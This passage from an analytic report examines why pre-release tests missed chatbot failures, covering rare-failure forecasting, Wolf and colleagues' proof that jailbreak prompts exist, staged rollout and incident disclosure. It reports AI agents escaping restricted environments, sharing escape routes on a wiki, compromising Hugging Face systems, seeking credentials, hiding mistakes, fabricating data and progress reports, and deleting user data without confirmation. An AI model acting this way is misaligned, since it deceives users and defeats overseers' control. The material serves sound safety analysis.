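| 10,000 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 |

A developer that sent each of the 1,000 test requests once would probably see no failures. The forecast would still be that a million similar requests are likely to include one that causes a failure about once every 15 attempts.

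To check their forecasts, the researchers had a model write large numbers of requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which they could calculate without generating thousands of replies. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, 72 per cent of the forecasts for the single worst request were that close.

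They also ran a smaller, more realistic experiment, sampling full replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku. In 75 per cent of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time.

An estimate that could be off by a factor of ten in either direction leaves a wide margin for a release decision, but it is far more informative than a report of no failures. The larger problem is that these experiments differ from a real release. Jones and colleagues extrapolated by a factor of a thousand at most, and they drew the test requests and the later ones from the same source. They did not study users who change what they ask, or attackers who learn from each refusal.

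### Why attackers make it worse

The rule of three bounds the failure rate only for prompts like those in the test. Suppose a developer samples 300,000 ordinary prompts, sees no failures and concludes that the rate is below 1 in 100,000. Even if that is correct, it doesn't rule out attacks. If one prompt in a billion defeats the safeguards, a sample of that size will almost certainly miss it, but an attacker who finds it can reuse it and post it online for others.

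Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove that, under certain assumptions, a prompt of this kind always exists. They describe the chatbot's text as a mixture of two sources, one badly behaved ($P_-$) and one well behaved ($P_+$):

$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha)P_+$$

The weight $\alpha$ is the bad source's share before the model has read any prompt. Safety training may make it tiny, but the theorem requires it to be above zero. There are two further assumptions:

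- **The bad source stays bad.** On a scale from −1 for very bad behaviour to +1 for very good, its average score never rises above some negative number $\gamma$, whatever text comes first.
- **The two sources stay different.** In text from the bad source, each new sentence favours that source over the good one by a factor of more than $e^\beta$, averaged on a logarithmic scale.

Then for any small number $\epsilon$ there is a prompt that brings the whole model's average score below $\gamma + \epsilon$, with a length in sentences of

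$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\alpha} + \ln\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \ln 4\right)$$

The proof works because a language model continues a prompt with the kind of text the prompt resembles. Suppose the bad source starts with a share of one in a billion and $\beta$ is 5. Each sentence in its style then multiplies its odds by about 148. The odds in its favour are roughly 1 to 2 after four sentences and 72 to 1 after five. If training made the bad source a thousand times rarer, the necessary prompt would grow by fewer than two sentences.

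Wolf and colleagues tested this on the chat version of Llama 2 13B. They trained a copy to express disagreeable attitudes and fed its sentences to the original. After a few sentences, the original began to write the same way. They estimated that $\beta$ was five times as large in the preference-tuned model as in the base model. They conjecture that preference tuning may make bad behaviour rarer but easier to trigger with the right prompt.

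### Where the proof may not apply

The most doubtful assumption is that a bad source exists and stays bad after any prompt. A language model gives every possible sentence some probability, so training can hardly reduce a bad sentence's chance to exactly zero. But a tiny chance of one bad sentence is not the same as a consistent source of bad behaviour in the mixture. The researchers could not extract such a source from a real model, so they used a specially trained copy as a substitute.

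The two sources must also stay different as the text gets longer. If the difference fades, the attacker may need a much longer prompt than the formula predicts. The result also covers only the next sentence, whereas useful instructions for a weapon would take many sentences.

The theorem covers a model with fixed parameters, including one with protective instructions placed before the conversation. It does not cover every safeguard a company can add, such as a separate classifier that could block the prompt or stop the reply. Wolf and colleagues note that a limit on prompt length could in theory protect a well-trained model.

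The proof supports the claim that further training of the same kind will leave another attack to find. It doesn't show that testers can't find that attack. If a five-sentence attack exists, a red team might find it before the public does. The time needed to find another attack matters a great deal in practice, and the UK AI Security Institute's tests showed that it varies widely between models.

### Releasing in stages and watching what happens

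People who accept this explanation still want testing before release, but they also want developers to plan for the failures it misses. A developer can release a model to a small group first, watch for trouble, and withdraw it quickly if necessary. Kalra and Paddock (2016) drew a similar conclusion about self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*. They argued that test driving could not show that the cars were safe, and they called for new testing methods and adaptable regulation.

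Suppose a chatbot handles 100 million conversations a day and a new version fails seriously in one of every 100,000. A full release would cause 1,000 serious failures a day. A release to one user in a thousand would cause about one a day, so after three days there would be a 95 per cent chance that at least one had occurred. If staff notice only one failure in ten, this stage has to last 30 days to give them the same chance of noticing one. They also have to look for the right kind of failure. A longer first stage would have limited the reach of the sycophantic GPT-4o update only if staff had been watching for flattery as well as unhappy users.

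Monitoring has to continue after the last stage. Zhao argues that a reliability claim holds only for a particular version and pattern of use, so a change to the model, its instructions or its filters can invalidate earlier results. Zhao suggests light monitoring between larger rounds of testing. Jones and colleagues propose tracking the highest elicitation probability in live traffic, which could warn a developer before a failure happens.

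Both forms of monitoring work best when the developer knows what to measure. To find problems that nobody has thought of, OpenAI has also searched past ChatGPT conversations from users whose settings allow it. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how a reasoning model looks for conversations in which the user's mood worsens, then tries to work out whether ChatGPT caused the change. Other steps group similar problems. Conversations with worsening mood were about twice as likely to contain a violation of OpenAI's written rules for model behaviour.

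In one case, a user made an ambiguous request for a spreadsheet macro to delete selected data. ChatGPT wrote code that deleted whole rows without asking for confirmation or making a backup, and the user then reported losing all their data. The fault would have been hard to detect from the request and the code alone, because the user's intention became clear only afterwards. In another case, ChatGPT promised to work on a task in the background, which it could not do, and invented progress reports while the user waited for hours.

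This search is poorly suited to finding sycophancy, because flattery often improves the user's mood. It could also miss a false statement that the user believes. Sheahan reports that the reasoning models found some problems that users apparently had not noticed, but does not estimate what share of all problems the search finds. The method is also recent. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5 was better at this work than o3, and o3 was better than o1, which Sheahan considers too weak for such audits.

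### Who bears the cost

The main objection to this approach is that it makes users test the product. Someone in the first stage may receive harmful advice or lose files without having agreed to take part in an experiment. A rollback can't recover those files or withdraw dangerous instructions that someone has copied. The explanation is also convenient for developers, who can call a failure unforeseeable when they simply stopped testing too soon.

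Defenders can reply that a company that waited until its chatbot had no rare failures would never release it. Medicine accepts a similar limit. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how drug safety specialists use the rule of three when a trial finds no cases of a suspected side effect, and continue to look for side effects after a drug goes on sale. But patients in a drug trial give consent, and a regulator decides whether the evidence is good enough for a wider release. Chatbot releases often lack these safeguards. A chatbot company could at least begin with informed volunteers, as OpenAI said after the GPT-4o episode that it sometimes would.

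The reply works only for failures that reasonable testing would not have found. When a treatment appears to have caused no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm, how many patients they studied and for how long. A developer could answer the same questions by publishing the number of trials it ran, how it graded them and the lowest failure rate it could have detected. OpenAI has done part of this in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), which gives 1 in 200,000 messages as the limit for its replay method.

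Staged release is also a poor safeguard when a single failure would be intolerable. If one successful request could help someone build a biological weapon, a small first stage reduces attackers' opportunities but doesn't eliminate them. In that case the developer needs both strong evidence from adversarial testing and safeguards that don't depend on the model refusing, or it has to withhold the dangerous capability.

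## Where the explanations disagree, and the evidence on each point

The four explanations of why testing did not stop these failures make different predictions on three points.

| Explanation | Would a test available at the time have caught the failure? | Have failures receded as developers test for them? | Do outsiders find what developers miss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing obliged the developer to stop | Yes, or one already had | Mostly where a bad result is costly for the developer | They often publish what the developer already knew |
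| Tests and training rewarded the same thing | Yes, if it did not measure approval | Yes for checkable answers, no for praise and advice | Yes, if they measure something else |
| Tests did not resemble real use | Only with prompts like those of real users | More on the tests than in use | Users do, but testers with artificial prompts mostly don't |
| No finite set of tests finds every failure | No, except by luck | Common failures yes, rare ones and attacks much less | Yes, and each new group finds more |

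### Whether an available test would have caught the failure

A test caught o3's hallucination before launch. The GPT-4o update is harder to judge because OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process. OpenAI later wrote that its offline evaluations "weren't broad or deep enough to catch sycophantic behavior" and that its A/B tests lacked the right signals.

OpenAI could have used an existing sycophancy test. Anthropic's had been public since 2022, and OpenAI's own written rules for model behaviour had a section on sycophancy, as Steven Adler, who once led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, pointed out to Fortune (2025) the day before the rollback. A week after the rollback, Adler (2025) concluded in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* that OpenAI hadn't run the right tests, and asked what they would have shown.

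Adler could test only the repaired ChatGPT, because OpenAI had withdrawn the faulty April version. The repaired model sided with the user's stated preference in some set-ups and went against it in others. This is evidence that the repair was incomplete, but not that a test would have flagged the April version.

Some of the public tests would probably have missed the sycophancy. Multiple-choice questions about politics don't measure whether a model praises a bad business plan. Huang and Zhang later found that a model could resist one kind of pressure and give in to another. The closest match was the 2023 test in which a user asks for comments on an argument or poem and claims to have written it. OpenAI would also have needed to run that test on the old version for comparison, because every chatbot of the time flattered users to some extent.

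Such a comparison is cheap. Suppose the old model praises weak work in 20 per cent of cases and the new one in 35 per cent. With 200 prompts for each model, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{200} + \frac{0.35 \times 0.65}{200}} \approx 0.044$$

The gap of 15 points is more than three times that, so chance would produce it less than one time in a thousand. These rates are invented, but the April update was so effusive that users noticed within days, so the real difference probably wasn't much smaller.

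Flattery also depends on what the model knows about the user. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Calacci, 2025) used two weeks of real conversations from 38 people, so it is a useful check on the Meta experiments, which used invented users. Adding a memory profile increased agreement by 45 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some models also became more agreeable when the added context had nothing to do with a real user. A test that starts every conversation from scratch could therefore understate flattery in a product with memory, such as ChatGPT.

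*Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (Rajtmajer, 2026) describes a way to test for flattery where no answer is objectively right, which is sometimes said to be impossible. The researchers gave seven models posts from two Reddit forums, presenting each post once as a stranger's account and once as the user's own. If a model criticises the stranger more than the user, the difference measures sycophancy without anyone having to decide who was right. The models consistently softened or withheld criticism of the user, and did so more when the user seemed lonely or distressed. They often gave vague answers instead of agreeing outright, which a test that counts only agreement would miss.

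The usual completion test could have revealed the privacy leakage if the developer had run it on a model without chat training, though it probably would not have revealed the odd repetitive task that exposed the memorised text. A developer could have caught any particular published jailbreak trick by trying it, but could not have caught every combination of tricks, and an attacker needs only one that works.

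On this point, the evidence least supports the idea that the failures were too rare to find, except for jailbreaks and the particular attack on ChatGPT's training data. OpenAI could settle the sycophancy question by running the 2023 tests on the version it withdrew, the version before it, and the separate candidates it had combined, but it has not published such a comparison. If the old tests show a clear jump in sycophancy, the failure could have been caught and OpenAI had not looked for it. If they show no jump, the explanation that tests were unrealistic becomes much stronger.

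### Whether the failures have receded

The broadest evidence comes from Stanford. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, took 50 widely cited findings about language models and repeated the original set-ups on 20 models from eight developers, released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding they fitted a trend line to the size of the effect against the models' release dates. They then compared the line's value on 30 September 2026 with the original result:

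$$e = \frac{\text{fitted effect in September 2026}}{\text{effect in the original paper}}$$

An $e$ of 1 means the effect is as strong as first reported, and 0 means it is gone. Queen and Zou call a finding expired when $e$ is 0.2 or less. For example, a 2023 study found that 55 per cent of the citations in ChatGPT's literature reviews were fake, so that finding expires once the fitted rate falls to 11 per cent.

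By this standard, 22 of the 50 findings (44 per cent) had expired, 17 (34 per cent) had weakened, eight (16 per cent) persisted and three (6 per cent) had grown stronger. The table gives the results most closely related to the four failures. Prompt injection, which is related to jailbreaking, uses instructions hidden in a web page or document to take control of the model.

| Failure | Finding | Verdict |
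|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Abandoning a correct answer when challenged | Expired |
| Sycophancy | Praise that follows the user's preference | Strengthened |
| Hallucination | Inventing citations | Expired |
| Hallucination | Inventing names of software packages | Weakened |
| Hallucination | False statements in niche subjects | Weakened |
| Privacy leakage | Revealing private details from meeting summaries | Expired |
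| Jailbreaks | Giving in to jailbreaks and prompt injection | Weakened |

Expired effects lasted about 16 months on average after publication, according to Gubailovsky's (2026) account in the Russian magazine TechInsider. Models stopped overthinking simple arithmetic within about six weeks of the paper that described it, while one racial stereotype lasted more than three years.

"Expired" describes a trend across models, and Queen and Zou point out that an effect can expire while remaining strong in some of them. The term also describes results on only one set of prompts, some of which had been public for more than three years, long enough for developers to train on them or close imitations.

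Models do much worse on harder versions of the same tests. Newer models mostly keep a correct answer when a user challenges it in the original way, but they often gave in during Tang and colleagues' 25-turn arguments. In that study, a simulated user who adapted to the model's replies got it to abandon more answers than a script written in advance did, and emotional appeals were the tactic most associated with giving in. Models have largely stopped leaking details from meeting summaries, but agents that write emails still often share personal facts with the wrong people. The meeting-summary tests don't measure whether an attacker can extract training data.

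The finding on praise is the most interesting for the dispute over causes. In Queen and Zou's results, the findings that have expired mostly concern failures of ability, and those that persist or have grown mostly concern preference and judgement. This is roughly what one would expect if developers can train against errors that have a known correct answer but keep rewarding whatever people like.

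By contrast, Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, reports that leading models are not becoming more sycophantic over time. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, from August 2025, reported that sycophantic replies fell from 14.5 per cent for GPT-4o to below 6 per cent for GPT-5 on the company's own test. These results don't strictly contradict Queen and Zou, because all three measure different things. A model can become less effusive in general and still adjust its opinion of a poem to suit the person who asks. But given these results, one strengthened finding is not enough to conclude that chatbots in general flatter more than they used to.

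Schwardmann's experiment with 1,500 people and 30 kinds of decision also challenges the view that user approval inevitably pushes models towards flattery. Participants did not prefer a more sycophantic adviser. Although the AI's advice flattered them and favoured their initial leanings, it moved them away from those leanings on average. Most experts surveyed had predicted the opposite. Making the adviser more sycophantic reduced this shift. Cheng and colleagues had found a preference for flattery, but they studied quarrels, where the alternative was a reply that took the other side. People may want flattery about personal conflicts but good information about decisions such as investments.

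Even a clear decline in these failures would not show that testing caused it. Findings that models fail at counting letters and at arithmetic in unusual number bases have also gone out of date, and no developer is known to have held back a launch over either failure. Newer models know more and reason better, which would reduce invented citations whether or not developers tested for hallucination before release. Timing does little to separate the two explanations, because developers introduced better models and better tests together.

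Improvements in the newest models also take time to reach the public. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and estimated that at least 146,932 citations from 2025 alone were invented. Preprint moderators and journals caught only a fraction of them. *The Shelf Life of LLM findings* (Turner, 2026) notes that the best models now fabricate citations at a rate near zero. Both can be true, because researchers in 2025 used models from that year or earlier, often cheap ones, and some will still be using them.

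Published research also lags behind model releases, which makes current models look worse. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) examined 1,845 publications that compared language models and found that the median model was 474 days old when the study appeared online. In 2026, 503 of 732 such publications tested a model at least a year old. Turner cites an April 2026 paper on university assessments that drew conclusions about generative AI from GPT-4o. A failure rate in a recent paper may therefore come from an old model, in which case it is weak evidence that release testing still doesn't work.

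A developer could separate the effect of testing from that of general progress by publishing scores for every candidate model, including those it rejected or retrained. If testing is responsible for the improvement, the rejected candidates should score worse than the released ones. Outsiders could get a rougher answer by comparing, over several releases, behaviours that can block a launch with those the developer only tracks. On the second question, the cause is still unsettled, but the pattern of which behaviours have faded favours the shared-reward explanation for praise and the limits-of-testing explanation for jailbreaks.

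### Whether outsiders find what developers miss

Outsiders found the leak of ChatGPT's training data and most of the well-known jailbreaks, and ordinary users drew attention to GPT-4o's flattery. But OpenAI was the first to find o3's hallucinations and GPT-5.6's destructive behavior, through its own tests.

This comparison is biased in favor of outsiders, because faults that internal testers find and fix before launch usually stay private, while those that outsiders find are publicized. Nobody can therefore work out from public cases what share of all faults internal testers caught.

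In summer 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI tried a more direct comparison by running their own safety tests on each other's released models, with some outer safeguards switched off. Both published their results in August. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 went along with harmful requests from simulated users more readily than it had expected. It also found some sycophancy in every model it tested from either company except o3. In OpenAI's hallucination tests, Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 declined up to 70 per cent of questions when unsure, while o3 and o4-mini answered more questions and got more wrong.

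The findings were not a complete surprise, since OpenAI already knew that o3 guessed too much and had promised sycophancy tests a few weeks before the exercise. The exercise was useful because it put each company's models through tests that the company's own staff had not designed or trained against. This directly addresses the worry about shared rewards, but it does less about unrealistic prompts, because both companies relied heavily on artificial scenarios. Two laboratories with similar methods may well miss the same problems.

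Government testers have been most useful on jailbreaks. The UK AI Security Institute has found jailbreaks in every system it has tested, as one would expect if no amount of testing finds every attack. But the institute mostly works on severe misuse, and a government red team checking whether a model helps with bioweapons would have had little reason to notice that GPT-4o was praising people's business plans.

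Outsiders can also find things the developer knew and had not published. In September 2026 a group led by the Nightingale Collective reported about 17,000 posts by AI agents on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had been almost dormant for ten years. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), the researchers used deleted pages to reconstruct what happened. The agents were doing timed research tasks and used the wiki to share answers and ways out of their restricted environment. The posts began on 24 May. Visitors from OpenAI's network started browsing the site on 21 June, and the posts stopped the next day.

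OpenAI acknowledged the episode the day after the report came out, more than ten weeks after the posts stopped, and explained that it had treated misalignment largely as a research question. When its models broke out of a test in July and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI handled it as a security breach and disclosed it the next day. The company had an established procedure for security breaches but not for misalignment, which probably explains much of the difference. The earlier episode is a clear example of a failure that a company knew about but was not obliged to report, though it involved agents in development rather than a chatbot's replies to customers.

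OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* followed on 16 September 2026, along with reports on six incidents. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, set out how it works. Any employee can flag a suspected case, and the safety and alignment teams assign it to one of three tracks:

- **Ready for disclosure.** OpenAI reports the case publicly within six business days.
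- **Minor investigation.** It reports within 12 business days.
- **Larger investigation.** This is mostly for complex cases involving other organisations, and it takes longer.

If employees want a case disclosed and are overruled, they can take it to senior management. OpenAI may publish an initial notice before it has finished investigating, but legal and security obligations can delay the details.

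The earliest of the six incidents dated from October 2025, so under the old arrangements the public waited 11 months to learn about it. The deadlines would be a large improvement if OpenAI keeps to them, but they are voluntary. The company also decides which cases qualify and which track each one goes on, so it could leave an embarrassing case on the third track.

Most of the incidents concern agents that hid mistakes, looked for login credentials they weren't supposed to use or got around their isolation. Two come close to the failures of ordinary chatbots. In one, a model made up earnings data it had been asked for but could not find. In the other, models uploaded data and an image to public file-hosting sites without asking the user, a form of privacy leakage. None resembles the GPT-4o episode, and it is unclear whether a chatbot that had become too flattering would count as misaligned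 enough to report.

Kai Chen of OpenAI told Fried and Sabin that the incidents happened because security controls were not good enough and models had improved faster than the company expected. Many security experts think basic controls could have prevented a lot of these incidents. That would make neglect a better explanation than bad luck, at least for agents with internet access.

The most useful information a disclosure could include for the dispute about testing is whether a pre-release test for the fault existed, what the result was and who saw it. Outsiders could then separate failures that were never tested for from those that tests missed and those that were known before release, without relying on leaks or lawsuits.

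Companies could also measure how much their testers miss. Before outside testers begin, the developer would lodge a sealed list of the faults its own staff had found. Afterwards both sides would compare lists. If insiders found $n_1$ faults, outsiders found $n_2$ and $m$ faults are on both lists, then a rough estimate of the total is

$$N \approx \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

Biologists use the same method to count fish in a lake. If insiders found 40 faults and outsiders found 30, with 20 in common, the outsiders rediscovered half of the insiders' list. Their 30 is therefore probably about half of all the faults, which gives a total of 60. Together the two groups found 50, leaving about ten undiscovered. If only five faults overlapped, the estimate would rise to 240, with 175 undiscovered, and more testing before release would seem unlikely to find most of them.

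The estimate assumes that the two groups search independently. If they use the same benchmarks, they will find the same easy faults and the estimated total will be too low, so it would be best to repeat the exercise with several kinds of outsider, such as a rival laboratory, professional red-teamers and ordinary volunteers. A fault that only the volunteers found would be good evidence for the unrealistic-test explanation.

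### Which explanations fit which failures

The table covers the best-documented case of each failure. For privacy, that is ChatGPT's memorised training data, not the chats that OpenAI's website exposed.

| Failure | Nothing obliged the developer to stop | Tests and training rewarded the same thing | Tests did not resemble real use | No finite set of tests finds every failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
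| Sycophancy in GPT-4o, April 2025 | Good fit: OpenAI knew the risk and did not run public tests | Good fit: user approval counted in both | Poor fit: the A/B test used real users | Poor fit: the flattery was common |
| Hallucination in o3, April 2025 | Best fit: OpenAI measured it and launched | Partial fit: right-or-wrong grading favours guessing | Poor fit: an artificial test found it | Poor fit: it happened on a third of test questions |
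| Leak of ChatGPT's training data, 2023 | Unclear: OpenAI's privacy tests are not public | Poor fit: training did not reward recitation | Poor fit: ordinary use had not exposed it either | Partial fit: the attack was obscure, but a test of the base model could have found the memorised text |
| Jailbreaks of GPT-4 and Claude, 2023 | Partial fit: developers expected some to work | Poor fit: a successful attack lowers the test score | Partial fit: plain requests missed disguised ones | Best fit: new combinations keep working |
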